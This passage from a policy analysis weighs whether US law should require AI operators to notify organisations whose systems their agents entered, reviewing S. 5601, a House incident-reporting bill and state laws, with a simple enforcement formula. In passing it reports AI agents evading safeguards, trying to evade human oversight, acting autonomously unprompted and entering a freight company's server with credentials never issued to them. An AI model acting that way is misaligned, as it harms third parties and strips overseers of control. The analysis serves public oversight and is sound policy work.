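In October, US officials announced a requirement to notify affected parties, but the requirement appears to have no basis in statute. It may still put real pressure on companies that depend on government goodwill, though an affected party could not enforce it in court.

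In Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a supplier would have to meet two tests. It must have, or be seeking, Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

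These suppliers would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the suppliers would have seven days to report worrying conduct by a model after finding it material. They would also have to describe past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

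Banks presents the bill as protection against insiders and theft by foreign rivals, while Gillibrand stresses the lack of guardrails on military AI. Neither purpose has much to do with protecting third parties' servers. The bill would give an affected party direct notice only if the agent had entered one of the Pentagon's own systems.

A House bill by Nathaniel Moran is broader. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight. As described, the bill would have covered the activity of OpenAI's agents in July without requiring evidence of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The department would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

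S. 5601 was still in the Senate Armed Services Committee on 21 October. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such a law could help an affected party recover its losses, but only if that party knew whose agent was responsible.

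### Should the law require notice to affected parties?

The best argument for a statutory duty is that breach law already depends on such notice. Legislators gave the freight company 72 hours or 30 days to act because people need to know quickly when someone has taken their data. An operator can prevent those periods from ever starting by staying silent, which is currently lawful.

People and institutions with very different interests support at least part of this case. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police objected to hearing so late. Kwon supports mandatory disclosures, although he did not set out who should receive them. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce wants the standards that apply to other high-risk scientific research. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, and that reasoning applies at least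 as well to notices.

The most serious objection to requiring notice is liability, because the recipient learns whom to sue and gets much of the evidence. Companies are likely to react by putting investigations under a lawyer's direction, as an article in National Law Review advises. A statute could reduce the problem by providing that a notice is not an admission of fault, while still letting the recipient prove its case with the underlying records. It should not grant immunity, because the affected party would then pay for the operator's mistake.

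OpenAI and participants in NIST's May workshop both wanted time for analysis before a notice is due. Existing law has largely solved this problem, since the GDPR accepts information in stages and all three state laws allow amended reports. Moran's bill would similarly require an initial report followed by supplements.

Overlapping regimes burden large developers. If both bills passed, a single grave incident could require reports to the AI Office, California's emergency office, New York's new office, two authorities in Illinois, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The states recognised this problem, and their laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead. All seven reports would go to governments, so the burden is a better argument for merging them than for not notifying the organisation whose server the agent entered.

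California's legislature also feared that public incident reports might endanger safety or hamper the response to an incident, but that concern does not apply to a private notice.

The scope of a duty would matter more than its deadline. If it applied only to frontier developers, it would have covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases in 2026 but not the consultancy's. The better rule would apply to any operator that reasonably believes its agent has done one of the things suggested earlier as grounds for a first notice, such as using a credential it was never issued. New York's reasonable-belief standard and 72-hour deadline would suit this rule well. Small firms would have little need for an exemption, since they could comply with one short email.

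Enforcement would be difficult, because an operator that says nothing will often go undetected. If a notice costs the operator K, the penalty for silence is F and the chance of being caught is q, a company that cares only about money will notify when

q > K / F

If K is $50,000, the figure invented earlier, and F is $1 million, California's maximum, q must exceed 5%. If the operator expects a lawsuit and puts K at $500,000, q must exceed 50%. The freight company's log shows only a stolen password, so the actual value of q could be well below either threshold.

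Higher fines would help, and so would legal protection for more of the people who could report problems. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 itself. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it does not protect companies that test models from retaliation. One such company, Irregular, told Google and Meta in July what their models had done.
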